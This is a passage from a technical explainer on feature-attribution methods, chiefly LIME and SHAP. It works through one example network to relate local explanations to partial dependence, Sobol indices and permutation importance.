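Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

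where the sum runs over the perturbed cases z and the weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a distance, and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how fast the weights fall. A perturbed case at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02. The term Ω(g) keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K features. Finding the best K features exactly is intractable, so they choose them with the lasso, a regression method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen ones by least squares.

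In one example of LIME, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The explanation lists sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, so a doctor can compare it with her own judgement. The time LIME needs depends on the number of perturbed cases and the speed of the model, not on the size of the dataset. With 5,000 perturbed cases, explaining a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

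Ribeiro and colleagues require *local fidelity*, meaning that the explanation must match the model's behaviour near the case. A feature can matter globally without mattering locally, and vice versa. They concede that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed cases and showing the user the result.

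### LIME on the example network

For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2, the network predicts 1.7. If LIME draws its perturbed cases from the same distribution as the data, x2 is still 1 in half of them, and the network's output is 3·x1 + x3. In the other half, x2 is −1, and the output is −3·x1 + x3.

Let w be the weight of a flipped case relative to an unflipped case with the same x1 and x3. The surrogate has room for only one slope for x1, so least squares gives it the weighted average of 3 and −3:

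slope of x1 = (3 − 3·w)/(1 + w) = 3·(1 − w)/(1 + w).

This slope is about 2.45 at w = 0.1, 1 at w = 0.5, and 0 at w = 1. Flipping x2 adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, so w equals exp(−4/σ²), and the kernel width therefore determines the slope. Similarly, the slope of x2 is three times the weighted average of x1, which shrinks from 0.5 towards 0 as the kernel widens.

| Kernel width σ | w | Slope of x1 | Slope of x2 | Slope of x3 |
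|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 2.89 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 1.32 | 0.10 | 2.45 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1 |
| No distance weighting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row explains the same prediction of the same network. With a narrow kernel, the slope of x1 is close to 3, which is the slope of the case's ICE curve. Without distance weighting, it is 0, like the slope of the flat PDP. The order of the features also changes, with x1 first for narrow kernels and x3 first for wide ones.

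Checking the surrogate's fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggest, would help here. The surrogate reproduces about 94% of the weighted variance in the outputs at σ = 1, but only 10% without distance weighting. An analyst who saw the 10% would know not to trust the flat slope, but could not tell this from the coefficients alone, because a slope of 0 is plausible.

### Bins in the tabular version

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME for text and images, and the public software also has a version for tables. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the table version's default settings, which differ from the simple version above. The software cuts each continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a perturbed case, it picks a bin at random for each feature and draws a value from a normal distribution restricted to that bin.

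Instead of these values, the surrogate receives a 1 for each feature that is in the same bin in the perturbed case as in the original, and a 0 for each feature that isn't. The weights also depend only on how many features have changed bins. So a coefficient in default tabular LIME estimates how much higher the prediction is when the feature lies in the case's bin than when it lies outside it, rather than a slope. The output reads something like "age between 40 and 55 raises the risk by 0.1".

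Bins make the output easier to read, but Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation then depends only on which bins the case falls in. It stays the same while the case moves within its bins, and can change completely when the case crosses a boundary. The quartiles of x1 are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the example case, with x1 = 0.5, is on the boundary at the top of the third bin. If flipped cases have a relative weight of 0.1, the coefficient of x1 is 0.82 for the example case and 2.45 for a case with x1 = 0.51, which is in the fourth bin. The network's slope is 3 on both sides of the boundary, and its predictions for the two cases differ by only 0.03.

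For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients are proportional to those of the model. They also prove that a feature the function never uses gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. These are minimal requirements, but it's reassuring that LIME meets them.

In *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg study a slightly simplified version of LIME that weights perturbed cases by their actual distance from the case being explained. They derive a formula for the coefficients when the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative, its slope in that feature when the others stay fixed. But the constant of proportionality depends on the kernel width and the edges of the bin, and for some widths it is zero, so an important feature disappears from the explanation.

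For example, suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and its value in the case being explained is 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg use the weight exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is the distance from the case and ν is the kernel width. The weighted perturbed values then centre on 0.5/(1 + ν²). At a width of about 0.69, they are symmetric about the middle of the bin, so the feature has the same average inside the bin as outside. LIME's coefficient is therefore 0, however steep the model is. At smaller widths, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the model's slope.

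The bins cause this problem, since *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without bins recovers the coefficients of a linear model when the number of perturbed cases is large. Some software, including the R package iml, leaves out the binning.

Bins also mean that an analyst can't make the explanation more local just by shrinking the kernel. With Garreau and von Luxburg's formula and a width of 0.1, a perturbed case with a single feature in a different bin has a weight of e^−50. Practically all the weight then goes to cases with a 1 in every column. These cases are identical as inputs to the surrogate, so it can only fit a constant. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel et al. (2022) got this result for a random forest on a wine dataset, where all of LIME's coefficients were zero at a width of 0.1.

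There doesn't seem to be a principled default either. Gaudel et al. report that tabular LIME sets the width to 0.75 "with no further explanation", while *Explaining the Explainer* gives the default as 0.75 times the number of features. For the credit card network, which has 23 features, the width would be 0.75 under the first rule and 17.25 under the second. An analyst who publishes a LIME explanation should state the width and preferably show how the explanation changes with it.

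### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take a different approach, based on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's earnings among its members when the earnings depend on who works with whom. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

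The rule needs to know what every subgroup would earn alone. For a set S of features, the *value function* v(S) is the expected prediction for somebody who knows the case's values for the features in S and nothing about the rest:

v(S) = E[f(x) | the values of the features in S].

If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction for the case. The features of the example network are independent, so computing v(S) just means fixing the features in S and averaging over the others. For the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2:

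| Known features | Expected prediction v(S) |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| x1 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 |
| x3 | 0.2 |
| x1, x2 | 1.5 |
| x1, x3 | 0.2 |
| x2, x3 | 0.2 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1.7 |

Knowing x1 alone does not change the expected prediction, because x2 could be either 1 or −1. Knowing both raises it to 1.5. The *SHAP value* of feature i is its average contribution over all the sets it could join:

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)!/M! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

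where M is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorials come from counting orders. Imagine revealing the features one at a time, in random order, and crediting each with the change in the expected prediction when its value appears. The SHAP value is the average credit over all orders.

Three features can be ordered in six ways. x1 gets a credit of 1.5 in the three orders where it comes after x2 and 0 in the other three, so its SHAP value is 0.75. By the same argument, x2 also gets 0.75. x3 always adds 0.2. The SHAP values sum to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.2 = 1.7, which is the prediction minus the average prediction of 0. SHAP therefore splits the effect of the interaction equally between x1 and x2.

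Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by proving that it is the only one with three properties, among explanations that add up one number for each feature present:

- *Local accuracy*: the average prediction plus the SHAP values equals the prediction.
- *Missingness*: a feature that is missing from the case gets 0.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every set, its SHAP value does not fall.

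The proof takes the value function as given, so a different rule for averaging over the unknown features would give different SHAP values with the same three properties.

LIME does not guarantee local accuracy. Without distance weighting, its surrogate for the example network is g = x3, which predicts 0.2 for a case where the network predicts 1.7. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) lists LIME alongside SHAP as a method whose scores add up to the prediction, but LIME's scores do not do so in this example.

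### KernelSHAP

The number of sets doubles with every feature. Three features give 8 sets, and the 23 features of the credit card network give about 8.4 million. Each v(S) is an average over many runs of the network. Lundberg and Lee therefore propose *KernelSHAP*, which estimates the SHAP values from a sample of the sets, with the same kind of weighted regression that LIME uses.

Each row of the regression stands for one set S. It has a 1 for every feature in the set and a 0 for every other feature, and the target is v(S). The coefficients are the SHAP values, provided that a set of size s has the weight

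(M − 1)/[C(M, s)·s·(M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the regression to match the average prediction and the actual prediction exactly. With three features, each of the other six sets has a weight of 1/3. Fitting those six rows of the table, with the coefficients constrained to sum to 1.7, gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.2 again.

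LIME and KernelSHAP weight perturbed cases differently. LIME gives less weight to cases that have little in common with the original. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to sets in which either nearly all features or very few are known. With 23 features, a set of 22 known features has a weight of 0.043, and so does a set of just one, where the other 22 values come from elsewhere in the dataset. A set of 11 has a weight of about 0.0000001. SHAP is local in the sense that it explains one prediction, but it isn't limited to the neighbourhood of the case.

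Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, a faster approximation for neural networks that works backwards through the layers. It requires access to the weights, so it is not a black-box method.

### A slope and a share

For x3, the LIME coefficient in the example is 1 and the SHAP value is 0.2. The coefficient is the change in the output per unit of x3, while the SHAP value is how far this value of x3 moves the prediction from the average. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. A feature at its average therefore has a SHAP value of 0, even if the model is very sensitive to it.

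The SHAP value and the slope can also have different signs. If the case had x1 = −0.5 instead of 0.5, the SHAP value of x1 would be −0.75, but the slope would still be 3. Both are correct, because the low value of x1 has lowered the prediction and increasing x1 would raise it.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to act on an explanation. A loan applicant who asks why her score is below average needs something like SHAP values. To find out how earning slightly more would change her score, she needs a slope or, better, the ICE curve. It is easy to mistake a SHAP value for the effect of changing a feature. In the example, x1 has a SHAP value of 0.75, but setting x1 to its average of 0 would lower the prediction by 1.5, because the part of the interaction that SHAP assigns to x2 would also disappear.

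### Credit for features that the case does not use

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that both methods have a deeper flaw, which remains even with independent features and exact computation. A local explanation, in their view, should give no credit to a feature that neither influences the output nor depends statistically on features that do. They use a function that switches between two linear formulas:

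- if x6 ≤ 0, f = a1·x1 + a2·x2
- if x6 > 0, f = a3·x3 + a4·x4

For a case with x6 ≤ 0, changing x3 has no effect on the output. But the SHAP value of x3 is K·a3·(x3 − E[x3]), where K is proportional to the probability that x6 is positive. This is because SHAP averages over sets in which x6 is unknown, so the second formula might apply.

The effect can be large enough to rank a feature that the model does not use for a case above one that it does. Suppose that all the coefficients are 1 and all the features are uniform on [−1, 1]. For a case with x6 ≤ 0, the model uses x1 but not x3, yet the SHAP value of x1 is 0.75·x1 and that of x3 is 0.25·x3. If x1 = 0.2 and x3 = 0.9, x1 gets 0.15 and x3 gets 0.225.

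LIME has a similar problem whenever perturbed cases with x6 > 0 have some weight. Without bins, the coefficient of x3 equals a3 times those cases' share of the total weight. A narrower kernel reduces this share, whereas SHAP has no equivalent setting.

Neural networks with ReLU units are also piecewise linear, because the output is a linear function of the features as long as the same units are active. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP has trouble expressing local importance for these networks too. Their theorem covers box-shaped regions, where each boundary is at a fixed value of one feature. The boundaries in a ReLU network are usually tilted, like the line x1 + x2 = 0, where the unit ReLU(x1 + x2) switches on. Their exact formula therefore does not apply to most networks, but SHAP should still have the same problem, because it averages over the other features whatever the shape of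 the regions.

In the example network, x1 contributes 3·0.5 = 1.5 to the prediction when x2 = 1. Its SHAP value is half of that, because x1 comes before x2 in half of the orders, and the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel while x2 is still unknown.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what a local explanation is supposed to measure. Lundberg and Lee define a SHAP value as the change in the expected prediction from learning a feature's value, averaged over all orders in which the features could be learned. They never claimed that it measures the local slope. By their definition, x3 deserves some credit, because someone who knew only that x3 = 0.9 would be right to expect a prediction of 0.45 instead of 0. Amoukou and Brunel describe both methods as attempts to approximate the model linearly near the case, which is true of LIME but not of SHAP.

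Judging features by their slope in the case's own region also has a problem. In the example network, the formula for that region is 3·x1 + x3, so x2 would get no credit, even though flipping it would change the prediction from 1.7 to −1.3. This seems at least as misleading as giving some credit to x3 in the other function. Amoukou and Brunel avoid the issue in their experiments by leaving switching features such as x6 out of the scoring. They also acknowledge that it is hard to define a "ground truth explanation".

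The argument is stronger against LIME, because Ribeiro and colleagues promised an explanation of the model's behaviour near the case. If LIME gives weight to a feature that has no effect there, it fails to provide that explanation. I expect the argument to matter for SHAP mainly as a warning to readers that a high SHAP value does not mean that changing the feature would change this prediction.

Amoukou and Brunel also ran simulations, including one on this function with all four coefficients equal to 1. For each case, they checked how many of the two features used were among the top two in the explanation. SHAP got 41% right and LIME 53%. The SHAP figure is puzzling because exact SHAP values give used features 0.75 times their value and unused ones 0.25 times, so ranking by them should get about 80% right. The derivation is therefore better evidence for their argument than the simulation.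 Their own alternative, R-LOCO, measures importance within groups of similar cases.

### Instability and disagreement

LIME's explanations can also change from run to run, because the perturbed cases are random. In the example without distance weighting, the estimated slope of x1 would typically differ from its true value of 0 by about 0.06 with 5,000 perturbed cases, and by about 0.4 with 100. Using more perturbed cases solves this problem, but the explanations still depend on the kernel width. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on a German credit dataset with 1,000 rows and 20 features, and computed LIME coefficients at two kernel widths, one half the other. About 20% of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths.

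SHAP has no kernel width to choose, and its values are deterministic if the analyst can compute every v(S) exactly. In practice, KernelSHAP samples the sets and averages over a limited number of background cases. With 200 background cases, the average of x2 in the example would typically be off by 0.07, so v(S) for x1 alone would be off by about 0.1.

When explanations of similar cases differ, the cause may be the model rather than the explanation method. Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for this difficulty in telling whether a poor result in a test of explanations comes from the explanation or the model. Analysts can't check the explanation against the true importance of each feature, because they can't read those values off a black-box model.

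In an early large comparison of how well explanation methods agree, Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to four tasks and named their finding the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). They argue that asking which method is correct usually makes no sense, because each defines importance through its own assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent.

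In a more recent comparison, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) predicted defaults on 32,581 loans with four gradient boosting models and a neural network. A small second network combined their outputs. SHAP and LIME shared 8 of their top 10 features, but the rank correlation among those 8 was only 0.43, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with so few features (p = 0.18). Only one feature was in the top three of both lists. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

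These rankings are averages over many applicants, 100 for SHAP and 50 for LIME, so they don't show how often the methods disagree about a single applicant. Some of the difference could also come from the choice of applicants. But the example network suggests that we should expect the methods to disagree even without noise. SHAP ranks x1 and x2 jointly first and x3 last, while LIME with a kernel width of 5 ranks x3 first and x2 last. Averaging the two lists, as Pratama and Tseng do with their scores, would mix LIME's slopes with SHAP's shares of a difference, and they conclude that their average is not a consensus.

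Pratama and Tseng also report that the SHAP value of income was positive for about half of the applicants and negative for the rest. They treat this as a sign of instability, but it need not be one. In the example network, the SHAP value of x3 is x3 itself, so it is negative for half of all cases, although raising x3 always raises the prediction by the same amount. A model in which higher income always lowers the risk would show the same pattern, because some applicants earn more than average and others earn less. To find out whether the effect of income changes direction, they would have to compare slopes or ICE curves.

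## How local and global explanations are related mathematically

For x1 in the example network, permutation importance is 6, the partial dependence plot is a flat line at 0, and the SHAP value is 0.75 for the case x1 = 0.5, x2 = 1, x3 = 0.2. All three results come from the same interaction, 3·x1·x2. They differ because the methods attribute different amounts of it to x1, and because SHAP explains one case while the other two summarize the whole dataset.

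### Splitting a function into parts

A *functional decomposition* writes a model's output as a constant, plus an effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair of features, and so on up to an interaction among all of them. For three features, it looks like this:

f = f_0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_3(x3) + f_12(x1, x2) + f_13(x1, x3) + f_23(x2, x3) + f_123(x1, x2, x3)

This formula alone does not determine the parts, since anyone could add 5 to f_1 and subtract 5 from f_2 without changing the sum. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use a rule from functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that dates back to the 1940s. Let F_S be the expected output when the features in the set S have known values and the others vary. Then

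f_S = F_S − (the sum of f_T over every smaller set T inside S, including the empty set).

So each part is what a group of features adds jointly, beyond what smaller groups within it already account for. For the example network:

- f_0 is the average prediction, which is 0.
- f_1 is the PDP of x1 minus f_0, which is 0 everywhere. The same goes for f_2.
- f_3 is the PDP of x3 minus f_0, which is x3.
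- f_12 is the expected output for known x1 and x2, which is 3·x1·x2, minus f_0, f_1 and f_2. All of those are 0, so f_12 = 3·x1·x2.
- f_13, f_23 and f_123 are 0, because nothing is left for them to account for.

The parts depend on the data as well as on the network. If x2 equals 1 for 75% of the cases, its average is 0.5 and the PDP of x1 has a slope of 1.5. Then f_1 = 1.5·x1, and the interaction shrinks to f_12 = 3·x1·(x2 − 0.5). Part of the interaction has become a main effect (a one-feature effect), although the network is the same.

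If the features are independent, every part except the constant averages 0 and no two parts are correlated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the parts. In the original example, x3 has a variance of 1/3 and 3·x1·x2 has a variance of 3, which add up to the output variance of 10/3. In the 75% version, the variance of 3·x1·x2 is still 3, with 0.75 from the main effect of x1 and 2.25 from the interaction.

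A complete decomposition is both a global and a local explanation. Its parts are functions that describe the network everywhere, and their values at one case add up to that case's prediction. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) proposes using it for both purposes. But the decomposition has one part for every set of features, or about 8.4 million parts for the credit card network. In practice people read summaries of it, such as PDPs, SHAP values and permutation importance.

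### From partial dependence to SHAP

SHAP needs the expected prediction v(S) for every set S of known features. *Marginal masking* means drawing the unknown features from the dataset regardless of the known values. This gives

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

where x_S stands for the case's own values and X_rest for the values drawn from the data. This is the partial dependence formula, with a set of features in place of a single one. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, define the payout for SHAP in exactly this way, except that they subtract the average prediction so that the empty set gets 0. The subtraction doesn't affect the SHAP values, which depend only on differences between payouts.

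Each value of SHAP's value function, v(S), is a point on the partial dependence plot (PDP) for the features in S. In the example case, v(S) for x1 alone is the height of the flat PDP at x1 = 0.5, which is 0. For x1 and x2 together, it is the height of the two-feature partial dependence surface at (0.5, 1), which is 1.5.

Revealing the features in random order then splits each interaction equally among its features, because the last of them to appear gets all the credit for it. In terms of the decomposition:

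SHAP value of feature i = f_i + 1/2 of each two-way interaction with i + 1/3 of each three-way interaction with i + …

For x1 in the example case, this gives 0 + 1.5/2 = 0.75 again.

An analyst could also fix the position of x1 in the order. If x1 always comes first, it gets no credit for interactions, and if it always comes last, it gets full credit. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effect on this basis:

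- The *pure effect* is f_i alone. It equals the height of the PDP at the case's value, minus the average prediction.
- The *partial effect* is the SHAP value.
- The *full effect* is f_i plus every interaction that involves feature i. It equals the prediction minus the average height of the case's own ICE curve, with the average taken over the feature's values in the data.

In the example case, the ICE curve for x1 is 3v + 0.2. Its average height is 0.2, so the full effect of x1 is 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. The pure effect of x1 is 0 and its partial effect is 0.75. For x3, all three effects are 0.2.

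The three effects can have different signs. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* uses the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 and the case x1 = 1, x2 = −0.7. If the features are independent and have mean 0, the main effect of x1 is 1 and the interaction is −1.4. The pure effect of x1 is therefore 1, its SHAP value is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and its full effect is 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. In the paper's version, the features are also correlated, and the main effect and interaction contributions to the SHAP value cancel out. A SHAP value can therefore be near zero even when the main effect and the interaction are both sizeable.

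Pure and full effects also take much less computation than exact SHAP values. For 23 features, they require 48 expected predictions: one for each feature alone, one for each set that leaves out a single feature, the average prediction and the prediction itself. Exact SHAP values require 8.4 million, one for every subset of features.

### Importance curves for single cases

Permutation importance looks like a purely global number, but it too is an average of curves for single cases. Casalicchio and colleagues define the *individual conditional importance* (ICI) curve of case i as

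ICI_i(v) = L(y_i, f(v, x_rest of case i)) − L(y_i, f(case i)),

where L is the loss and y_i is the true outcome. The curve shows how much worse the prediction for this case gets when the feature takes the value v. It uses the same predictions as the ICE curve, but compares them with the true outcome.

Suppose again that the true outcome equals f. For the example case and squared error, the ICI curve of x1 is 9·(v − 0.5)². It is 0 at the case's actual value of 0.5, 2.25 at v = 1, and 20.25 at v = −1. The curve's average over all values of v is 5.25. Casalicchio and colleagues call this average the local importance of x1 for the case. The local importance is 3 for a case with x1 = 0 and 12 for a case with x1 = −1 or x1 = 1.

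The average of all the ICI curves is the *partial importance* (PI) curve, which for x1 is 9·v² + 3. Averaging this curve over the values of x1 in the data gives the permutation importance, 9/3 + 3 = 6. Averaging the local importances over all cases also gives 6.

The same ICE predictions give a flat PDP if the analyst averages them, but an importance of 6 if the analyst averages their losses.

Casalicchio and colleagues recommend looking at the curves as well as the final score. The PI curve shows which replacement values increase the error most, and the ICI curves can reveal a few suspicious cases that account for much of a feature's importance. An ICI curve can also go below zero, which means that a replacement value improves the prediction. If the true outcome for the example case were 2 instead of 1.7, changing x1 to 0.6 would make the prediction exactly right.

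### Permutation importance as a variance

With independent features, squared error and a true outcome equal to f, permutation importance has a simple interpretation in terms of the decomposition. Take one case and hold x2 and x3 fixed. The original x1 and the shuffled x1 are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the outputs before and after shuffling are also two independent draws from one distribution. The squared difference between two such draws averages twice their variance. Therefore

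permutation importance of x1 = 2·(the average, over all cases, of the variance of f when only x1 varies).

When only x1 varies, the parts that don't contain x1 stay constant. The average variance is therefore the sum of the variances of the parts that contain x1. In sensitivity analysis, the field that studies how uncertain inputs affect a system's output, this sum is called the unnormalised *total Sobol index*. For x1 it is 0 + 3 = 3, so the permutation importance is 2·3 = 6. For x3 it is 1/3, so the permutation importance is 2/3.

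Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, credit this link to Gregorutti (2015). They describe the result as twice the explained variance lost when the feature is removed from the model. This also explains why the example's leave-one-covariate-out importances, which are the total Sobol indices, were exactly half of the permutation importances.

The variance of f_i alone is the *closed Sobol index* of the feature. It is the global counterpart of the pure effect and equals the squared standard deviation of the PDP. The total index equals the average squared standard deviation of the ICE curves. For x2, that standard deviation is 3·|x1|, and its square averages 3. The scores that Palar and colleagues compute from PDPs and ICE curves are closely related to the two Sobol indices. Palar and colleagues average the standard deviations without squaring them, so x2 scored 1.5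 instead of √3, or about 1.73.

The condition that the true outcome equals f can be relaxed to allow random noise, which on average adds the same amount to the loss before and after shuffling. Systematic errors can make the two measures differ. If a network outputs x1 but the true outcome is unrelated to x1, the total Sobol index of x1 is 1/3 and its permutation importance is 0.

The factor of two also depends on the definition. Fumagalli and colleagues first average the shuffled predictions for each case, then compute the loss of that average. With squared error, this gives 3 for x1 instead of 6 and halves the other scores in the example too, so the ranking stays the same. With absolute error, their definition gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, while ordinary shuffling gives 2, 1.5 and 0.67, so x1 and x2 tie only under their definition. Bénard and colleagues found three definitions of permutation importance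 in popular random forest packages and proved that they converge to different quantities.

### Three choices behind every explanation

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds on the classification by Fumagalli and colleagues and describes an explanation as the result of three choices.

The first choice is how to mask a feature, or remove it from the input. *Baseline masking* replaces it with one fixed value, such as its average. *Marginal masking* draws its value from the dataset regardless of the other features. *Conditional masking* draws its value from cases that match this one on the known features, so that v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where S is the set of known features.

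The next choice is what behaviour to explain. A local explanation uses the masked prediction for one case. A global explanation uses either the variance of the masked predictions across all cases or their loss. The last choice is how much to count interactions between features. Pure effects exclude them, partial effects count them partly, and full effects count them fully.

| Method | Masking | Behaviour | Interactions |
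|---|---|---|---|
| PDP, minus the average prediction | Marginal | Local, at every value of the feature | Not at all |
| SHAP, with marginal masking | Marginal | Local | Partly |
| Centred ICE curve | Baseline | Local | Fully |
| Closed Sobol index | Marginal | Global, variance | Not at all |
| Total Sobol index | Marginal | Global, variance | Fully |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Global, loss | Fully |

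The table lists the PDP as a local method because each point on it is the pure effect of the feature for any case with that value. When the analyst plots it over the feature's whole range, it becomes a global summary.

The table has no global method that counts part of an interaction toward each feature, but applying the Shapley formula to variances instead of predictions produces one. In the example, x1 and x2 would each get half of the interaction's variance, or 1.5, and x3 would get 1/3. The three values sum to 10/3, the variance of the output. Amoukou and Brunel point out that these global values can't be negative, whereas local contributions can be positive for some sets of known features and negative for others, and so cancel out.

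When the features are independent, marginal and conditional masking are identical, because the values of some features give no information about the others. When features are dependent, the two kinds of masking can differ even without interactions. Herbinger and colleagues use the function 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x3 is −1 or +1 with equal probability and x4 is normally distributed around x3 with a variance of 1. Under marginal masking, the pure effect of x4 is 2·x4. Under conditional masking, it also includes the average value of x3 among cases with that value of x4. At x4 = 1, that average is about 0.76, so the pure effect is 2 under marginal masking and about 2.76 under conditional masking.

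Baseline masking can differ from both, even with independent features. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that using the feature averages as the baseline gives the same result as marginal masking if the features are independent and the function is linear in each feature separately. The formula 3·x1·x2 + x3 is linear in each feature, but the example network departs from it at x2 = 0, the average of x2. Masking x2 in the example case therefore gives −1.3 with this baseline and 0.2 with marginal masking.

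LIME is hard to place in the classification because it weights perturbed cases by distance. If the features are independent and LIME uses neither bins nor distance weighting, its slope for a feature depends only on that feature's main effect, because the interactions are uncorrelated with each individual feature. This is why the slope of x1 was 0 at that setting. With a narrow kernel, the slope also depends on the interactions.

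### What the local gap says about the global one

Herbinger and colleagues show that any difference between two local explanations that use the same masking is a weighted sum of interactions. In the example, the full and pure effects of x1 differ by 3·x1·x2, which is 1.5 for the example case. The SHAP value differs from the pure effect by half as much.

They also prove that, with independent features, the average squared gap between full and pure local effects equals the gap between the corresponding global variances:

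E[(full effect − pure effect)²] = total Sobol index − closed Sobol index.

The theorem is stated as a sum over all features, but the proof works for each feature separately. The gap between the local effects is the sum of all interactions that involve the feature. These interactions have mean 0 and are uncorrelated, so the mean squared gap is the sum of their variances. This equals the total index minus the variance of the main effect.

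For x1, the left side is the average of (3·x1·x2)², which is 3. The right side is 3 − 0 = 3. For x3, both sides are 0.

An analyst can therefore estimate how much a feature's local explanations differ without computing any of them. If the conditions for the Sobol link hold, the average squared gap is half the permutation importance minus the squared standard deviation of the PDP. For x1, the average squared gap is 6/2 − 0 = 3, so the full and pure effects typically differ by √3, or about 1.73. If x2 equals 1 for 75% of the cases, the average squared gap is 6/2 − 0.75 = 2.25, and the typical gap is 1.5. Under these conditions, a flat PDP and high importance, described earlier as a hint of an interaction, also show how large the interaction is.

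The same reasoning limits how far SHAP values can differ from the PDP. SHAP gives a feature at most half of any interaction, so the average squared gap between its SHAP values and its pure effects is at most a quarter of the average squared gap between its full and pure effects. For x1, the SHAP gap equals this limit, 0.75.

These are averages, and a single case can be misleading. Fumagalli and colleagues use the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3 with independent features that average 0. For a case with x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, the two interactions are 1 and −1. The pure and full effects of x1 are both 1, so x1 might seem to have no interactions, but its SHAP value is 1 + 1/2 − 1/3, or about 1.17.

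Fumagalli and colleagues also found large gaps between pure and full effects in a gradient-boosted tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude, so an analyst who looked only at pure effects would have thought that income hardly mattered. Unlike the terms in the example, these terms can't all be variances, because the pure interaction between latitude and longitude was negative. When features are dependent, the terms also contain covariances, and Fumagalli and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that the two features are partly redundant.

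### When the methods must agree

Suppose the network is additive, with a one-feature function g_i for each feature. Under marginal masking, the pure, partial and full effects of feature i all equal g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i. If the SHAP values of a feature are plotted against its values for many cases, the points lie exactly on the feature's PDP after the PDP is shifted down by the average prediction. Permutation importance reduces this curve to a single number, which is twice the curve's variance under squared error and no systematic errors.

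This result holds even if the features are correlated, as long as all the methods use marginal masking. Conditional masking gives the same answer only if the features are also independent. Fumagalli and colleagues show that when features are dependent, conditional masking creates interaction terms even for a linear function.

The methods can give consistent results for some features even when the network isn't additive. The example network has a strong interaction, but x3 isn't part of it. All the local effects of x3 are 0.2 for the example case, its PDP is a straight line, and its permutation importance of 2/3 is twice the variance of that line.

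Local and global scores can agree in this sense even if they have different values or give different rankings. For example, a case with x3 = 0 has a SHAP value of 0 for x3, although x3 matters globally. Herbinger and colleagues use the term disagreement only when two explanations describe the same behaviour and differ because of masking or interactions. An analyst therefore needs the SHAP values of many cases to compare SHAP with permutation importance.

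Agreement between methods also does not show that the network is right. *XALIGN* (2026) compares LIME with KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, on German credit data. The methods gave similar patterns for features such as the duration and amount of the loan. The paper treats this as evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of one technique, but not as proof that they are correct or causal. The evidence is weaker than agreement among three independent methods would be, because KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP both estimate Shapley values. The paper's advice to treat disagreement as a diagnostic signal rather than noise fits the mathematics well, because if the masking is the same, a gap between exact pure, partial and full effects can only come from interactions in the network.

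Estimated pure and full effects can also differ by chance, but using the same background cases for every expected prediction avoids much of this error. For an additive network, both effects then equal g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i over those cases, so they match exactly, even with only 200 cases. If an analyst draws new cases for each calculation, the effects will differ slightly, and she might mistake the difference for an interaction. For a network with interactions, the size of the gap still depends on the background sample, so she should repeat the calculation with other samples before reporting it.

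## Correlated features and off-data inputs

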